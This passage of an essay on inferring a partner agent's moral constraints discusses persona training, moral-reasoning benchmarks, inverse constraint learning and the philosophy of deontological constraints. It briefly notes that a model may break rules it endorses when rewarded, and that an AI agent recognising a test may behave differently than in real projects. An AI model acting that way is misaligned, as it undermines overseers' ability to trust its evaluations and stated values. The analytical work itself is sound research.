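A's case will often lie outside the examples that the developer used. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how well a trained moral outlook carries over to new cases. They wrote four constitutions: consequentialist, deontological (based on Kant), virtue-ethical, and "subordinate", which tells the model to take its goals from humans. For each constitution, they took Mistral 7B, a small language model trained only to be helpful, and trained a version of it on 1,000 further examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers. The other half were answers to harmful requests, which a larger model had revised to fit the constitution.

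The harmful requests covered many topics in the broad version of the training, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow versions. The researchers then tested the models on a wide range of topics. The original model gave harmful answers more than 90 per cent of the time, and even the worst of the narrowly trained models did so about 56 percentage points less often. Training on one topic therefore made the models refuse harmful requests on others, which is another reason for A not to infer much from a gap in the published rules.

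All four constitutions lead a model to refuse to help someone rob a shop, so such refusals cannot show which outlook the model has picked up. To identify the outlook, Del Pinal and colleagues used 360 statements of moral belief and asked whether the model would say each one. They gave a model up to 4 points for agreeing with its own theory more than with the other three, and up to 4 for agreeing with that theory more than the other models did. A model whose ranks were random would average 5 out of 8.

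| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The consequentialist and deontological results are the most useful to A. Consequentialist training made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training did the opposite, even though the training examples were answers to harmful requests, not statements of theory. The virtue ethics scores are less informative because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The subordinate models did no better than chance. Del Pinal and colleagues attribute the low score after broad training mainly to hedging, since that model openly disagreed with only 5 per cent of the statements about deference. Still, a reader of its constitution would have expected it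 to endorse deference clearly.

The study's main weakness for predicting refusals is that it only measured which statements the models endorsed. A model may endorse a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences and then break one when a task rewards it. The experiment also used a single small model, and an agent that negotiates for a laboratory would probably be far larger and have had much more training.

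*MOREBENCH* (2025) covers larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but it measures the quality of their written moral reasoning. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, for which 53 experts, most with doctorates, wrote criteria for good reasoning. In a further 150 dilemmas, models must reason within one of five moral theories, and another language model checks their written reasoning against the experts' criteria. The models averaged 65.9 out of 100 on Kantian deontology and 64.8 on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, compared with 58.0 on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested parties.

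*MOREBENCH* describes this as partiality towards the first two theories, and suggests that academic writing or training methods may have favoured them. A high score on Kantian reasoning shows that a model can apply Kant's theory when told to, but the model may not act on that theory otherwise. The results are therefore more relevant to A than to B. If A is a language model trying to work out what a Kantian partner would refuse, it should expect to miss some considerations an expert would raise. The choice of model also matters, since scores on contractarianism ranged from 27.3 to 72.2.

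### Partners unlike oneself

When A has no data, asking what it would refuse in B's place can be a poor way to predict what B would refuse. In the footbridge answers, 27 per cent of the 1,401 philosophers in the table accepted pushing. If each of them assumed that a randomly chosen colleague agreed with them, they would be wrong about 39 per cent of the time. Always predicting that the colleague rejects pushing, whatever their own view, would reduce that to 27 per cent. The philosophers who accepted pushing would do worst by relying on their own view, because 73 per cent of the others disagree with them. A consequentialist planner is in the same position if most of its possible partners have constraints.

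If A and B come from the same population, A's own view is still evidence about B's, but it counts only as much as one more answer to the survey. If B is a different kind of agent, such as an AI system that another developer trained, A's view may not be evidence at all.

A also needs to decide how firmly to hold its starting estimate. Suppose it estimates that 20 per cent of laboratories like B object to animal experiments, based on either 2 objections among 10 laboratories or 20 among 100. If A has only one proposal to make, the sample size makes no difference, because only the 20 per cent enters the calculation. But the sample size matters if A then hears that two more laboratories of the same kind have objected. With the sample of 10, its estimate rises to 4 in 12, or about 33 per cent, and it should give up plan 1. With the sample of 100, the estimate rises to 22 in 102, or about 22 per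 cent, and plan 1 is still the better choice. With an unfamiliar partner, A should reason as if it had seen very few cases, even if it has a large survey of some other group.

When A knows nothing about B's constraints, it makes more sense to give most possible rules a low probability and keep track of the total than to give each rule a probability of one half. There are countless possible rules, so at one half each, A would expect almost any plan to break one that B holds. If a plan might break any of seven rules, each of which B has a 5 per cent chance of holding, the chance that B holds at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30 per cent, which is enough to make A give up plan 1. This assumes the rules are independent. If B is likely to hold several together, as the trolley answers suggest, that chance is lower. A should also set aside some probability for rules it has not thought of, and should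 give no rule a probability of exactly zero, because nothing B did later could then change A's mind about it.

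## Inferring constraints from what the partner does

Once A can see what B does, it can update its starting probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B has a constraint against animal experiments, and then learns that B has turned down three contracts that involved them. A constrained B would have turned down all three. If an unconstrained laboratory in B's position would turn down such a contract 25 per cent of the time, it would turn down three in a row with probability 0.25³, or about 1.6 per cent. The probability that B has the constraint rises to

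0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³) = 94 per cent.

B's refusals are informative only if B had something to gain by accepting. Suppose the contracts were barely worth the trouble of arranging the experiments, so that an unconstrained laboratory would turn down 90 per cent of them. The same three refusals then raise the probability only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9³), or about 26 per cent.

This calculation treats the refusals as independent. If an unconstrained B might have turned down all three contracts for one shared reason, such as a closed animal facility, the three refusals count as one. With the 25 per cent figure, the probability then rises only to 50 per cent.

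### When B breaks its own rule

If B's constraint is absolute and B never makes mistakes, a single animal experiment proves that B does not have the constraint. But B may have broken its rule by accident, for example because a subcontractor used animals without telling it. Suppose a constrained B slips in 2 per cent of cases and, as before, an unconstrained B refuses in 25 per cent. After three refusals and one acceptance, the probability that B is constrained is about 29 per cent, still higher than A's initial 20 per cent.

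Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied what happens when agents allow for unintended moves. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Random errors sometimes reversed the move a player intended. One type of agent treated every move as intended, and the other estimated what its opponent had meant to do. Against an opponent that copied the other player's last move, the second type did better until the error rate reached 25 per cent, when the two did about equally well.

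When two agents of the second type played each other, they cooperated more than the simpler agents at an error rate of 5 per cent. Between 10 and 15 per cent, however, their cooperation fell to about a quarter of rounds and they scored worse than the simpler agents. Mahadew and Shock explain that when one agent wrongly suspected hostility and retaliated, the other had good reason to become suspicious too. A should therefore be careful about treating B's slips as evidence of bad intent if B is also trying to work out A's intentions.

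### Searching for the missing rule

So far, A has tested one rule that it already had in mind. Inverse constraint learning is a family of machine-learning methods that search for rules instead. The learner starts with a record of the agent's behaviour and the agent's reward, meaning what the agent is trying to gain. It identifies the higher-reward options that the agent did not take, then looks for the prohibitions that best explain why.

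*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that an agent chooses each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward, so it usually picks the better option. A prohibition removes some options and makes the remaining ones proportionally more likely. The single prohibition that best explains the agent's behavior is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing anything the agent did.

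Suppose A's model predicts that an unconstrained B would use animal experiments in 60 per cent of its projects, trials abroad in 10 per cent and cell cultures in 30 per cent. A then sees B choose cell cultures five times in a row.

| What B's rules forbid | Chance of cell cultures in one project | Chance of five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0.2% |
| Trials abroad | 33% | 0.4% |
| Animal experiments | 75% | 24% |
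| Both | 100% | 100% |

Assuming a rule against animal experiments makes B's choices about 100 times as likely. Adding a rule against trials abroad makes them about four times as likely again, though B may have avoided such trials by chance. In general, the rule that best fits the record is one that forbids everything B has not done. Scobee and Sastry avoid inferring such a broad rule by adding one prohibition at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stopping when the next would improve it by less than a set amount. A can get a similar effect by giving each prohibition a low starting probability. If A gives a rule against trials abroad a 5 per cent chance and already accepts the rule against animal experiments, the five projects raise that chance only to 18 per cent.

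In a simulated test, agents took the shortest route they could across a 9-by-9 grid while obeying prohibitions the learner did not know. From 100 crossings, the method recovered the prohibitions that shaped the routes. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway. With fewer than 10 crossings and a very low threshold for adding prohibitions, the inferred rules fitted the data closely, but many were false.

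Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They first learned which routes people prefer by observing walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The method then detected the obstacle, although it also marked a few free squares as forbidden. Similarly, A could first learn what B values from projects where animals are not an issue, then look at projects where they are. Otherwise, A risks using the same refusals to estimate both B's gains and B's rules.

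This method requires a finite list of situations and a model of how each act changes them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) removes both requirements by training a neural network to classify acts as allowed or forbidden. It alternates between training a simulated agent to maximize its reward under the current prohibitions and adjusting those prohibitions to rule out what the simulated agent does but the real one does not. In the paper's example, an agent takes a longer route to its goal over an upper bridge because a lion is blocking the lower one. The learner cannot see the lion, but it can infer that there is some reason not to use the lower bridge.

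### Learning from better offers

Many of these methods require the learner to try actions that may break the rules it is trying to learn. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only recordings of an expert that follows the rules. Their method makes small random changes to a stretch of the expert's behaviour and predicts what would have happened. If the changed version, followed by the best permitted continuation, would have earned more reward, it must break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have done it.

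This argument assumes that the expert always finds the best permitted option, which Zhang and colleagues do not expect to be exactly true in practice. Even so, their method worked well in simulation. In four mazes, the overlap between the inferred forbidden area and the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.71 for their method and 0.43 for the main earlier method. The earlier method did worse even though it also learned from runs that might have broken the constraint. In five simulated robot tasks, robots using constraints inferred by the new method broke the real constraints 35 to 97 per cent less often than robots using constraints inferred by the earlier method.

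The argument shows that the changed behaviour breaks a constraint at some point, but not which point. A has the same problem if B turns down a lucrative contract that includes animal experiments, a foreign sponsor and a secrecy clause, because any of the three could be the reason. A can learn more if B has accepted a similar contract with the same sponsor and secrecy clause but no animal experiments.

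The method also requires A to know B's reward. If A overestimates what B stood to gain from a contract, it may infer that B declined because of a constraint, when in fact B just had a better use for its time.

### Rules that look broader than they are

Even if we knew B's gains perfectly, its behavior might not show exactly what its constraint forbids. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver whose only constraint is not to hit trees. To obey it, the driver must also avoid every combination of position and speed from which a crash is unavoidable. They prove that the driver's best routes are the same whether the constraint forbids only the crash or all of these combinations too. A learner that sees only safe driving therefore cannot tell the two constraints apart, and existing methods tend to infer the broader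 one.

How much broader the inferred constraint is depends on the car, since a car with better brakes can safely get closer to a tree. The constraint may therefore be wrong for another driver with the same rule. Anwar and colleagues report that the constraints they learned transferred to agents with different bodies or goals, so the error may sometimes be small. But Qadri and colleagues show that a learner cannot assume it will be.

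B might likewise refuse to buy an animal facility because its investors would then insist on using it. A could wrongly conclude that B objects to owning such a facility. If A then assumed the same of another laboratory with B's rule but more patient investors, it would drop a plan that the laboratory would have accepted.

A may also misjudge which animals the rule covers. Suppose the rule covers either all animals or only mammals, and half of the animal projects in B's field use mammals. B names four projects it would never take part in, and all four use mammals. If B picked its examples at random from everything its rule forbids, all four would use mammals one time in 16 under the broader rule and every time under the narrower one, so the examples favour the narrower rule by 16 to 1.

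If other laboratories instead happened to offer B the four projects, and B refused them all, the refusals do not favour either rule, because B would refuse every mammal project under both. To tell the rules apart, A needs to see how B responds to a profitable project that uses fish. The same four projects can therefore be strong evidence about the rule's scope or no evidence, depending on who chose them.

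Some rules also depend on what happened earlier. B might allow animal experiments only after cell cultures have failed. Anwar and colleagues' method cannot represent such a rule because it judges each act without regard to the past. *ILCL* (2025) describes a method that learns constraints on the order and timing of acts. A would need to know the history of each of B's projects to use a similar method.

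### Learning the rules of a group

A newcomer to a group can combine evidence from all its members if they follow the same rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested this in a simulated world where agents eat apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One required agents to stay away from apples in other agents' territory, and another required the cleaner to clean the river whenever it was more than 30 per cent dirty.

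A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps, starting with a low probability for each of 68 possible norms. At each step, it worked out how likely the others' actions would be if they were following a given norm, and updated that norm's probability with Bayes' rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 95 per cent.

| Share of the 300 steps completed | Share of real norms learned | Share of learned norms that were real |
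|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.32 |

This was fast compared with methods that learn by trial and error, which can need millions of steps. But by the end, the agent had inferred roughly four of the five real norms and roughly nine false ones, and the share of false norms had grown the longer it watched. A planner that applied all of these norms would rule out many acceptable plans.

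Some of the false norms were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the agent concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. The others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty, so they never had the chance to break such a rule. Other false norms arose because the agent updated the probability of each norm separately. If a norm about a 30 per cent dirty river fully explains what the cleaner does, the same evidence should not make a similar norm about 40 per cent more probable, but this agent raised the probability of both.

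The agent also missed a real norm, which required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. After 300 steps, the agent gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. A may make the same mistake with a partner that sincerely accepts a demanding rule but often falls short of it.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using large language models to supply the starting probabilities. This might remove some of the odder false norms, since a model trained on a lot of text about human rules would probably assign a very low probability to a ban on walking near a dirty river. This approach would be less helpful for ruling out a plausible rule that B happens not to hold.

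The agent in the experiment also had an advantage that A may not have, because it correctly assumed that everyone followed the same norms. If A pooled the records of ten drug laboratories, it might learn the industry's customs quickly but miss a rule that only B follows.

An observer may even know how a robot partner chooses its actions. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots whose safety filters correct a planned action when it would be unsafe. An observer that knows how the filter works can infer the constraint from the corrected action, without the robots exchanging messages. The paper proves that the estimates converge under certain conditions and reports tests of the method on four-legged robots. A rarely knows this much about how another laboratory makes decisions.

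### Constraint, cost, inability or bluff

B may turn down an animal experiment because it has a moral constraint against it, because the experiment would use too many of its resources, because it can't run it, or because it is bluffing to get better terms, and the refusal can look the same in all four cases.

The learning methods often do not try to separate these reasons. Scobee and Sastry count anything prohibited or infeasible as a constraint. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Treating both limits alike is enough to predict what the car will do, but a planner who could supply a better engine would want to know which limit comes from the engine. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with skilled people who must control a robot through a limiting interface,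 which makes their movements indirect and slow. A robot that treated these movements as the proper way to do the task would be needlessly slow too.

When a partner avoids an action, it is hard to tell whether the partner is following a moral constraint or avoiding some practical disadvantage. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Their method assumes a consequentialist agent that scores outcomes on several values and takes a weighted sum of the scores. The method could therefore represent an absolute constraint only as a large finite penalty.

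A could also mistake a constraint for a general unwillingness to cooperate. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), agents estimate how inclined a partner is to cooperate, how strongly it returns favours, how consistently it acts and how much it cares about others, but none of these traits is a prohibition. If A used this model, it might take B's refusals as signs of selfishness, even if B would gladly accept any plan without animals.

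A can better distinguish between the explanations by changing the offer. It can raise the payment, supply the staff and equipment that B may lack, or make a final offer that leaves B nothing to gain by holding out.

| Why B refuses | A pays more | A supplies the means | A makes a final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute constraint | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| High cost | accepts if the payment covers it | refuses | refuses |
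| Inability | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| Bluff | may hold out for more | may hold out for more | accepts |

Each change tests only one of the alternatives to a constraint. Suppose A starts by giving each of the four explanations a probability of 25 per cent, and each change persuades 90 per cent of the partners it is aimed at and no others. If B refuses more money, the probability of a constraint rises only to 32 per cent, so B's reason for refusing is still unclear. The probability rises to 45 per cent if B also refuses the staff and equipment, and to 77 per cent if B then refuses a final offer.

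Portmore's test distinguishes a constraint from concern about the total amount of animal suffering, but it does not rule out every other concern. B would also decline to run one experiment to prevent two elsewhere if it were worried only about protests outside its own building, because stopping experiments elsewhere would not reduce those protests. Offering B more money would distinguish this worry from a constraint.

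No number of refusals can prove that a constraint is absolute. If B has turned down 8, 25 and 100 units, it may have an absolute constraint, a threshold above 100 or a cost above 100. For many projects, the difference doesn't matter. If A could never offer more than 20 units, for example, B would refuse in all three cases. The difference matters if the stakes could become much higher, as they would if the drug turned out to stop an epidemic. B's answers to cash offers would then be a poor guide to what it would do.

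Varying the conditions is often more useful than collecting more of the same evidence. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one fixed environment leaves an agent's reward ambiguous, but that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve it, and develops a way to choose them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) similarly chooses where demonstrators start and finish so that their routes reveal as much as possible about their constraints. A can likewise look for a case in which its remaining explanations predict different choices, since it would learn very little from a fourth mammal contract on the same terms.

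### Partners who misstate their constraints

B may claim a constraint it does not have. In the original table, it has no reason to do so, because no plan gives it more than the 8 it gets from plan 1. But if plan 3, which uses no animals, were worth 9 to B, then B would gain 1 unit by persuading A that B could not take part in any project with animal experiments.

A can compare what B would gain by pretending to have a constraint with what B would lose. If B turned down three animal contracts worth 8 units each before it had heard of A, it gave up 24 units. It probably didn't do that to gain 1 unit in a later negotiation. These earlier refusals are therefore much better evidence of a constraint than anything B does during the talks, when it may give up nothing by refusing.

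A reputation for having principles could still be worth 24 units if it helped B in many later deals. B would have to keep refusing animal experiments, at least in public, to protect that reputation. For most of A's purposes, this pretence would work like a real constraint until someone offered B more than its reputation was worth or B could run the experiments in secret. The wish to seem trustworthy, which Awad and colleagues used to explain differences between countries, could also lead B to state a stricter rule than it follows.

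B's requests can also show whether its constraint is absolute. A partner that wants more money has little to gain from claiming an absolute constraint, because no payment is supposed to change its answer. If B says that it would never experiment on animals and then names a price for doing so, either its constraint gives way above some threshold, or it has a strong preference against the experiments that enough money can outweigh, or it doesn't object at all.

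B may also hide a real constraint. If A could easily find another laboratory, B might lose the whole project by mentioning its objection. B's competitors might also use the information, for example by charging more for animal work once they know B will not bid for it. B may hope the question never comes up, or that it can change the plan after signing.

A should therefore treat B's silence as only weak evidence that B has no constraint. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that B has a constraint, and that half of the laboratories with such a constraint would not mention it during the talks. If B says nothing, the probability falls only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11 per cent. If B also leaves the animal work vague in the contract, keeps suggesting cell cultures or repeatedly delays hiring the staff, the probability should rise again.

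A can make it easier for B to reveal a constraint by offering plans 1 and 3 together. B can then choose plan 3 without explaining itself or risking the project. Plan 3 is worth 2 units less to B in the original table, so choosing it suggests that something about plan 1 bothers B. Adding a payment to plan 1 would then help show whether B has a constraint or an objection that enough payment could outweigh.

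If B is an AI agent and A can run a copy of it, A can present the copy with hundreds of invented offers that vary the species, the payment and who does the work. This would give A far more varied evidence than any human partner's history. The value of this evidence depends on the copy treating invented offers like real ones, and an agent that recognises a test may behave more strictly than it would in an actual project.

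## Whether the constraint covers only the partner's own acts

Once A thinks B has a constraint against animal experiments, A should first find out whose experiments the constraint covers. An own-acts constraint would allow Plan 2, in which A's laboratory runs the experiments, but a participation constraint would rule it out. B might also have a preventive constraint, which would require it to try to stop such experiments even in projects it has no part in. In that case, A has to consider what B will do if the talks fail, because B might campaign against A's work with another partner.

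B's past refusals to run animal experiments can't show which constraint B holds, because B would refuse under any of these constraints. Portmore's test can't show this either, since it is only about what B itself would do. A needs evidence from cases in which B had a different role.

| B's constraint | B is asked to run the experiments | B is asked to join a project in which A runs them | B hears that strangers will run them |
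|---|---|---|---|
| Own-acts | refuses | accepts | need not act |
| Participation | refuses | refuses | need not act |
| Preventive | refuses | refuses | tries to stop them |

### What B hopes others will do

B may also have a view about what other people should do. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who rejects constraints, distinguishes two views that defenders of constraints can hold. On the "quiet" view, a constraint gives a reason only to the person about to act. Onlookers have no reason to want that person to obey it, and may hope for a violation if it leads to a better outcome. On the "robust" view, onlookers should oppose the violation too.

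In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Chappell illustrates the two views with onlookers at the footbridge. Ard, who holds the quiet view, shouts "Push!" The man on the bridge tells Ard to do it himself. Ard replies that he mustn't, because killing is wrong. It would be just as wrong for the man on the bridge, but Ard says that isn't his concern. Anders, who holds the robust view, yells in protest and may even tackle the man to stop him.

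A can find out which view B holds by adding a question to Portmore's test. Suppose a third laboratory, C, could get two other laboratories to cancel their animal experiments by running a comparable experiment itself. Would B want C to run it?

| B's values | Would B run one experiment to prevent two? | Would B want C to do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs suffering, no constraint | yes | yes |
| Quiet constraint | no | yes |
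| Robust constraint | no | no |

Even then, A doesn't know whether B will sign plan 2. A quiet B might hope that A finds another partner and runs the experiments, yet refuse to help because helping would be B's own act. A robust B might still sign despite wishing that A would not run them, if its rule doesn't forbid joining. A could easily mistake "I hope somebody does this research" for an offer to take part.

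### The argument against the quiet view

Chappell thinks Ard cares more about his own moral purity than about the man who is about to die. A second objection is that nobody could want other people to follow a quiet morality. In *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, Chappell (2026) imagines seeing a newspaper headline about a real footbridge case and asks which ending we should hope for before reading on. He claims a decent person would hope the agent pushed, provided nothing worse followed. If so, everyone except the agent has a reason to want agents to be consequentialists, and even to teach consequentialism to anyone able to follow it competently. He concludes that either consequentialism is correct or morality is "lamentable" and well-meaning people should work together against it.

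Defenders of the quiet view have several replies. One reader of *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* suggested that an onlooker can be appalled by the people who commit the five killings without being appalled by the person who rightly declined to prevent them. Chappell accepted that this reply was available but was unsure whether it removed the awkwardness. Another reader pointed out that we sometimes regret being bound by a duty. A bodyguard may have to protect a client from a small harm instead of saving a bystander from a much larger one, and she can reasonably wish she were free to choose. Chappell answered that the bodyguard's special obligation to one person differs from a constraint.

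A quiet deontologist can also defend constraints in public without contradiction. People who break rules for the greater good often misjudge what the greater good is, so it may be better if most people believe in the rules. Chappell largely accepts this, though he doubts that it justifies opposing beneficial public policies.

### The argument against the robust view

The robust view avoids the problem in Ard's case, but Chappell argues in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) that it gives too little weight to people whom a violation could save. Suppose five murderers are each about to kill a different victim, and Protagonist can stop all five murders only by killing a sixth person. We can follow the argument by counting one ordinary murder as 1 point and scoring the worst outcome 0.

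1. In the worst outcome, Protagonist kills his victim for fun and the other five murders also happen. This scores 0.
2. Suppose Protagonist instead kills his victim to save the five, but fails. The same six people die, and he at least meant well, so this scores 0 or more.
3. If he succeeds, five fewer people are murdered. That must be worth more than the 1 point we give to a single murder, so this outcome scores more than 1.
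4. If Protagonist does nothing, five people are murdered. The robust view prefers this to the successful killing, so it must also score more than 1.
5. But five murders are only one fewer than the six in the worst outcome, so doing nothing should score exactly 1.

The last two steps contradict each other. To avoid the contradiction, a robust deontologist could deny that success matters so much once Protagonist has killed. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher who thinks we should generally not want others to commit harms we should not commit, defends roughly this view in a 2018 paper that *The Cost of Constraints* quotes. Setiya argues that someone who can be saved only by killing an innocent person is already in as bad a situation as if they were certain to die. Ethically, "the damage has been done". The case in which the killing succeeds therefore starts out as bad as the five murders and then gets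 worse. Chappell replies that this makes it nearly pointless to save the five, which is hard to accept from a view on which killing is so serious.

Cox and Hammerton (2021), who do not share Chappell's aims, also criticize Setiya's position. They argue in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* that it fails to capture some features of constraints. A reader raised a difficult case for Chappell's own assumption that onlookers should generally oppose wrongdoing. Six people want to kill for fun, and if the sixth succeeds, the other five will fail. It seems we should prefer the sixth to succeed, although his act is plainly wrong. Chappell called this "an interesting puzzle" and had no immediate answer.

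A doesn't have to decide who is right. But if A runs the experiments over B's objection and B then hopes that the drug works, A shouldn't conclude that B never really minded. B can oppose the experiments and still want some good to come of them once they are over.

A also cannot assume that either view is standard. Chappell reports that nearly every deontologist who commented on his paper about this problem ended up taking the quiet view, and that one journal rejected the paper on the grounds that nobody held the robust view. But these were a small number of academic philosophers, and ordinary people's reactions to the footbridge case seem closer to Anders's.

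### Whether a constraint gives a reason to stop others

Disapproving of A's experiments is still very different from trying to stop them. Segev, in *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, imagines an onlooker who could offer the man on the footbridge a drink that would make him fall asleep and forget the incident. Most of us feel that the onlooker should offer it, but the usual constraints do not explain why. They forbid doing harm, intending harm or using a person as a means, and an onlooker who stands by need not do any of these. Since standing by would also save five people, the usual theories seem to imply that offering the drink is wrong.

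A defender could say that constraints also forbid allowing someone to die as a means of saving others. An onlooker who lets the man push so that the five will live would then break the constraint too. Segev points out that, oddly, an onlooker who stands by out of laziness would not break it, because that onlooker does not intend the death as a means to anything.

The feeling that we should step in is also weaker in less dramatic cases. Few people would give up much to prevent a stranger from telling a harmless lie. Segev thinks we should save one person from losing an arm and a finger in an accident rather than save another from losing an arm in an attack. He also finds persuasion more appealing than physical force, especially persuasion based on moral reasons.

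This makes a strongly preventive constraint less likely than a participation constraint, at least if B's rule resembles the ones philosophers describe. If B wants to stop A, it is more likely to argue with A than to sabotage A's work. B might still have other reasons to interfere, because a partner that weighs animal suffering heavily will want to prevent experiments whether or not it has a constraint.

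### Degrees of involvement

Participation constraints vary in how much help they forbid. Catholic moral theology has long graded help with someone else's wrongdoing. Cooperation is formal if the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, and material if the helper contributes without sharing it. Material cooperation is proximate if the help is closely connected to the wrong, and remote if the connection is more distant. On the traditional view, formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation can be permissible for a good enough reason. The reason must be stronger when the wrong is more serious or the help is more proximate.

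A could therefore model a partner with this view as having an absolute constraint against formal cooperation and a threshold constraint against material cooperation. The threshold would rise as B's contribution gets closer to the experiments. Under plan 2, much depends on how the laboratories divide the rest of the work.

| B's task under plan 2 | Kind of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Choosing which animal experiments A should run | formal |
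| Preparing the doses that A gives to the animals | material and proximate |
| Working out how to manufacture the finished drug | material and remote |

The last two rows assume that B does not intend the experiments, which may be hard to establish. Wishing that no animals were needed does not establish it, since a person who uses a harmful means may also wish for a harmless one. B's reaction if A left out the experiments would be more informative. If B would complain that A had broken the contract, then the experiments are part of what B is asking for. If B would accept any reliable evidence that the drug is safe, B has a better claim to be cooperating only materially. A could help by leaving the testing method out of the contract, but this achieves little if both sides know that A will use animals and B is relying on it.

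Who suggests plan 2 may also matter. If B turns down plan 1 and asks A to run the experiments instead, B has recruited someone else to do what it considers wrong. If A was already planning to run them and B only contributes chemistry, B is less involved. A can sometimes make the plan easier for B to accept by proposing it first.

B may also object to taking part even when its involvement makes no difference to the animals. Suppose A would run the same experiments with another partner if B declined. B would see no harm in joining if it only weighs outcomes, but it may still refuse if it has a participation constraint. In that case, telling B that the experiments will happen regardless is unlikely to change its mind.

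### Disagreement about helping AI companies

Researchers and campaigners who worry about advanced AI disagree about how far a constraint on assistance extends. Some want to help the least irresponsible AI companies stay ahead of the others. Some of those who want to pause or ban the research suspect this breaks a "deontological bar", their term for a constraint. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander compares the dispute to the question of whether someone should become a concentration camp guard if they expect to be 90 per cent as brutal as the average guard. Taking the job would reduce total brutality, but many people would still think it forbidden.

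Alexander looks for a rule that explains such judgements. He first considers judging an act by what would happen if everyone did it, but this would seem to require Ukraine to abolish its army, since a world without armies would be better. He settles on a rule against doing anything that would be bad if everyone did it, with an exception for norms that have broken down so badly that obeying them would only help one's opponents win. This rule permits supporting an AI company, because many already exist and the norm against supporting them has clearly failed. Alexander notices that the same reasoning would permit taking the job as a guard, and he does not find a way to forbid the job without again implying that Ukraine should abolish its army.

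If B followed Alexander's rule, it might accept plan 2 as long as animal testing is normal in its industry and laboratories that abstain lose out, but refuse if most of its competitors stopped testing. A would then need to watch the industry as well as B. A shouldn't expect this of every partner, though. As in the example of the guard, many people would not feel free to join in a wrong just because it was already widespread.

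A reply, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that whether someone breaks such a bar depends on what they believe. For example, someone who works for an AI company breaks a bar against assisting great harm only if they think the company is likely to cause it. If they are wrong about the danger, critics should say so rather than accuse them of breaking a rule that depends on the critics' beliefs. The reply compares this with murder, which requires intent. We do not usually think that drivers break the rule against killing, even though driving carries some risk of killing someone.

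Commenters objected that rules are useful partly because they bind people who disagree, and that a rule applying only to people who already think the act is harmful cannot coordinate those who don't. One commenter added that "thou shalt not kill" would lose much of its force if it came with conditions about what the killer believed. The essay's author replied that most people already read such conditions into the rule.

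The laboratories could have the same disagreement. Suppose plan 2 uses fish larvae, which A believes feel nothing and B believes feel pain. If the rule depends on the actor's beliefs, B would break its constraint by joining, but A would do nothing wrong by B's standards. If the rule depends on the facts, B may think A is breaking it too. In both cases, A has to predict B's answer from B's beliefs about larvae.

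If the rule depends on beliefs, B would not break it by helping with experiments it knew nothing about. A would still wrong B by hiding them, and B would have to withdraw as soon as it found out.

### If every indirect harm counts

A participation constraint needs a limit, because almost everything we do contributes to some harm and would otherwise be ruled out. In Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's paralysis argument (2021), driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them will conceive a child later that day, and even a small delay means a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. The driver has then partly caused everything this child and its descendants go on to do. Over the centuries, that will almost certainly include serious harms, as well as many benefits.

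Deontologists usually hold that the reasons against causing harm are stronger than reasons for providing benefits of the same size. If harms count three times as much, for example, the trip is permissible only if it causes more than three times as much benefit as harm. Harm will also occur if the driver stays at home, but the driver will only have allowed it, which deontologists usually consider less serious than causing it. So it seems that the driver should stay at home, and that everyone should do as little as possible.

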